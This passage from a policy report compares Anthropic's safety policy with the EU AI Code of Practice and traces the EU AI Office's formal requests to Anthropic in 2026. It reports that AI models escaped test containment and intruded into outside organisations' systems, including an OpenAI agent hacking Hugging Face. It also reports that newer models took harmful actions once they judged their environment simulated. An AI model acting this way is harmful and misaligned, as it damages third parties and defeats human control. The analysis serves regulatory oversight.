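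| 14 March 2027 | Six-month update of the Model Report | Depends on the date of the last Risk Report |

The October date applies only if the AI Office believes Anthropic is acting in good faith and Anthropic promptly sends an interim report explaining why it is proceeding. The six-month update applies to a company's most capable models. Anthropic could skip it if the model had not changed, if a more capable one was due in less than a month, or if the model counted as similarly safe for every risk.

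If Anthropic decided that the September model was not significantly more capable, the RSP would require no new risk analysis for 7 to 20 weeks after release. The Code has no such exemption. It requires a Model Report even for a "similarly safe" model, with evidence that the model qualifies as one.

Anthropic publishes a system card, a document on a model's abilities and safety tests, with each new model family. The card covers part of what a Model Report requires, but a Model Report must also state the conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would fail, include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describe plans for developing the model over the next six months. Anthropic may redact a public Risk Report to protect trade secrets, but only national security law can justify redactions in a Model Report. Anthropic can refer in the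 Model Report to documents it has already given the AI Office.

The RSP is stricter than the Code for models that Anthropic uses only internally. If Anthropic determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, the RSP requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days. The Code requires a Model Report only when a model goes on the EU market.

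### External testing and review

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires qualified, independent outsiders to test a model for systemic risk in addition to the company's own tests. The Code makes exceptions for "similarly safe" models and for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the company must treat the missing tests as an additional source of uncertainty when it judges the risk.

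The evaluators need enough access and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. After release, the company must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

The RSP requires external review when a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Even a complete review would not satisfy the Code's Appendix 3.5, because RSP reviewers assess Anthropic's report and don't have to test the model.

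Anthropic uses outside testers, including METR and the British and American government AI institutes. METR has also examined Anthropic's claims about automated research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites METR's May 2026 review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at the company. Neither the review nor the assessment would count as a test for weapons, cyber or manipulation risks.

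The Trust must approve the reviewers for any RSP review, and they may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings, including their view of its redactions. The Code also requires evaluators to be independent, but it does not require them to publish their findings.

### Governance and publication

The Code presumes that a company assigns responsibilities properly under Commitment 8 if, among other things, a board committee or independent body oversees its handling of systemic risk and an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a broad role, and the board and Trust receive every Risk Report. But the RSP does not require the officer to be independent of research and product work, so Anthropic may have to show compliance another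 way, which the Code allows.

The RSP has detailed rules for reporting suspected violations. Staff can do so anonymously and choose between recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates, and a board member must be among the recipients for reports about the officer. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. The Code mentions working reporting channels and protection from retaliation only as examples of a healthy risk culture.

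One weakness is that Anthropic describes the anonymous channel as a way to report violations of its RSP commitments. An employee who suspected a breach of the FCF might have to use the general forum for safety concerns instead, even though the FCF is the document Anthropic uses for legal compliance.

The RSP requires a third-party review roughly once a year, while the Code calls for external assurance only "as appropriate". But the RSP's review does not consider whether Anthropic's procedures keep risk low enough, whereas the Code's annual Framework assessment must cover both whether the Framework is adequate and whether the company is following it.

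Anthropic also publishes more than the summaries that Commitment 10 may require. It releases its Risk Reports, discloses each redaction and shares the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. It publishes a redacted version of its goals, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and reports its progress on them. But Commitment 10 requires signatories to keep detailed records of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, and the RSP sets no retention period.

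### What outside assessments measured

Anthropic's best-known score is the 34% it received from Stelling and colleagues, who graded 12 companies' written commitments, rather than their practice, against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not from a draft or final version of the Code, so the score does not measure compliance with the Code. The median company scored 18%, and a company that combined the best commitments of all 12 would have scored 54%.

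Anthropic did best on having an executive risk officer, scoring 75% against a median of zero. Like every other company, it scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, a criterion close to what Commitment 4 requires. The study appeared in December 2025, before the RSP rewrite.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) makes a more direct comparison with the Code. Its tables set extracts from company frameworks beside the Code's measures, including the one on risk culture. The tables do not score compliance, and for Anthropic they use RSP 2.2.

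A companion table, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), shows that numerical limits are possible. xAI's framework required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries on chemical and biological weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The MASK limit also shows that a measurable threshold can be weak. According to Zhu, xAI had replaced that limit with general wording by June 2026.

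Zhu's study helps show how outdated these assessments are. It traced each commitment from RSP 2.2 to version 3.0 and found 86 material changes. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. Its announcement did not clearly identify 58 of the changes, and did not mention 27 of those even as part of a general category. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison for every version since.

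These counts depend on judgement. Anthropic's own Claude models helped with the first coding and carried out the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. Agreement in the checks was good on which changes were material, but weaker on whether Anthropic had announced them.

If Stelling and colleagues scored the RSP again, version 3 would probably lose points for dropping the firm commitment to pause, which they treat as essential when safeguards are inadequate. It might regain some points for the Risk Reports and the Trust's power to request external review.

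## How the AI Office has checked Anthropic since August 2025

As of 6 December 2026, the AI Office had sent Anthropic at least one formal request for information and was assessing the reply, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. In the first year, all contact was voluntary, and very little of it is public. Pressure on Anthropic grew in summer 2026, after it disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during safety tests.

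### The first year

Until August 2026, the AI Office could ask Anthropic for documents or access to its models, but could not require it to comply. In August 2025, MLex reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel to investigate possible violations in the meantime. The panel can't have done much of this work, because experts could still apply to join it until 14 September 2025, and on 31 July 2026 the European Commission announced that the panel had "recently held its first meeting".

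Nor does the public record show which Frameworks or Model Reports Anthropic has submitted, since companies send them to the AI Office confidentially.

The best-documented contact concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber skills that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in spring 2026. Members of the European Parliament questioned whether EU rules could deal with such models. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, replied in May that from 2 August the Commission would be able to request information and access models, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

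Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a similar answer to a written question about Mythos. She said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in that unit. Pisonero Hernández adds in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, but mentions no such offer to the AI Office. In July, Virkkunen described the Commission's response to advanced cyber-capable models only in general terms, as engagement with member states, AI providers and industry (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

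Restricting the release may have been a way of following the Code. In *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models*, Kuśmierz argues that Anthropic was following the guidance on reducing systemic risk, which includes staged access and vetted users. That is a fair reading of Commitment 5, on safeguards. But Anthropic said it restricted access to limit misuse and give defenders time to adapt, and a cautious release does not show that the company completed the Code's other steps. If the release put Mythos Preview on the EU market, Anthropic also had to give the AI Office a Model Report.

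### The incidents of summer 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had reached the computer systems of three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking abilities. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test transcripts after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

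Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the incidents. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Two of the three organisations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or that sensitive information had been stolen or exposed. It took full responsibility and suspended all cyber tests that could reach the public internet.

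Anthropic later found a fourth case of a model entering outside systems without permission, as Muncaster reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) on 10 September. In a follow-up assessment that month, Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of the Mythos 5 case. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates Anthropic considered concerning. They took these actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. It also noted that its commercial products have safeguards that the models in the original incidents lacked.

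The open connection was a containment failure, and better isolation would have prevented the intrusions. The follow-up test suggests that the models may also behave dangerously whenever they wrongly conclude that nothing around them is real, and isolation does not solve that problem.

### What Commitment 9 required

Commitment 9 applies to serious incidents, which the AI Act defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

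| Result of the incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying-out of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

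A company must report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

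If Anthropic's incidents were serious cybersecurity breaches, the five-day deadline applied. Anthropic started its review after OpenAI's disclosure, which came only days before Anthropic's, and had confirmed the three cases by 30 July. Its initial report was therefore due between late July and 4 August, depending on when Anthropic confirmed each case.

It is debatable whether the incidents were serious enough. Anthropic could point to the lack of lasting harm. But when a model attacks real organisations without anyone intending it, the incident involves two of the Code's four named risks, cyber offence and loss of control. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

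Lawyers and consultants have disagreed about whether even the Hugging Face hack had to be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required OpenAI's report.

No formal serious incident report from Anthropic is public. However, Commission officials confirmed on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents "bilaterally" before going public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by ARY News. If Anthropic's briefing contained the details the Code requires, the company could argue that the briefing served as its initial report.

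But the Commission distinguishes between briefing the AI Office and filing a formal incident report. When Euractiv asked about a later OpenAI incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. By that standard, early contact alone does not show that Anthropic met Commitment 9.

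The incidents also exposed a weakness in the reporting commitment. The deadline starts only when the company becomes aware of its model's role. The methods the Code suggests for finding incidents rely largely on outside information, such as media reports and tips from users, and would probably have missed at least two of these intrusions because the victims had not noticed them. Anthropic found them by searching its own test records, which it did only after a competitor's disclosure.

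### From informal talks to formal requests

On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". Its enforcement powers began two days later. On 10 August, an implementing regulation took effect. It sets out how the Commission evaluates models and how it opens and closes proceedings that may end in a fine (the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the text).

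The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in the last week of August. Virkkunen confirmed this in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. She did not name the recipients but said they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months.

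The questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

Virkkunen first publicly named Anthropic as a recipient in an October interview with the German news agency dpa, which Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) covered on 9 October. OpenAI and several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Asked about industry warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, Virkkunen suggested they might be partly marketing, but said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

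Virkkunen also gave two speeches about the requests that month:

- On 9 October she opened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel (SPEECH/26/2148). The Commission had called it to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how far people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. She told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics. One was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
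- On 14 October she spoke in Dublin (SPEECH/26/2150). She described the requests as "addressing issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She did not name the companies, as Constantin noted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

Two of these topics, security and external evaluation, are areas where Anthropic's RSP falls short of the Code.

Reports differ on when Anthropic received its request. Bloomberg's sources said it came in October and that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. But the topics Virkkunen listed in October closely match those she described in August, so Anthropic most likely received a request in late August that became public six weeks later. The questions Bloomberg's sources described were narrower, so the Commission may have sent Anthropic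 a second request in October.

### Reports of an investigation

News outlets have reported more than the Commission has confirmed. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the AI Office was investigating both companies over the hacks. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews also reported that the Office had sent its requests after deciding that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen's quoted remarks do not include that judgement, and Constantin noted that The Next Web had not independently verified the Euronews report.

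If the report is right, this is the AI Office's only known verdict on anything Anthropic has given it. Finding the voluntary documents insufficient would mean that the Office needed more information, not that Anthropic had broken the Act or that its Framework was inadequate.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. But a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc reported both accounts in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) on 6 December, and that was the latest position.

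The spokesperson's statement does establish that Anthropic replied. It does not reveal whether the Commission found the reply complete.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The Commission would have to address the AI Act's research exemption before it could fine Anthropic over the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before their release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, quoted in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, similarly excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers argue that these provisions put Anthropic's tests outside the AI Office's authority.

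Such an exemption makes sense because developers need to find dangerous behaviour before the public can use a model, and the law should not discourage them from looking. Anthropic made a similar point when it disclosed the incidents, though not as a legal argument. It wrote that it tests models for safety before release because it does not yet know what they can do, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

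The main counter-argument is that the safety duties cover a model's whole life, including the period before release. Signatories of the Code agree to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout. The Code cannot extend the Act, but Article 55 of the Act itself covers risks from developing a model, and the hacking tests were evaluations of the kind the article requires. If the exemption covered everything before release, the Commission could not penalise a company for reckless testing, even if the company later sold the model.

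One reading reconciles the two sets of provisions: a model that never leaves the laboratory stays outside the Act, but once a company puts a model on the EU market, the Commission can examine how it managed the risks during development. The result might then differ between Anthropic's three models. The internal research model would be the most likely to qualify for the exemption. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, much would depend on whether each was already on the EU market when Anthropic tested it, because the exemption would not apply to a model that was.

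Article 2(8) does not protect "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The models did act on real systems, but Anthropic meant its tests to stay inside a laboratory or simulation, which weakens the case for applying this exception to Anthropic.

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The alleged breach would then be Anthropic's poor preparation rather than the hacking itself. An open internet connection that nobody noticed would be strong evidence of poor preparation, but the Commission would still have to show that the duty to assess risk applied at the time.

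Anthropic has not publicly taken a position on the exemption, and it did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. It accepted full responsibility, but that is not an admission that it broke the Act. If Anthropic relied on the exemption, it would be arguing that the Act does not apply to a stage of development that the company agreed to cover when it signed the Code.
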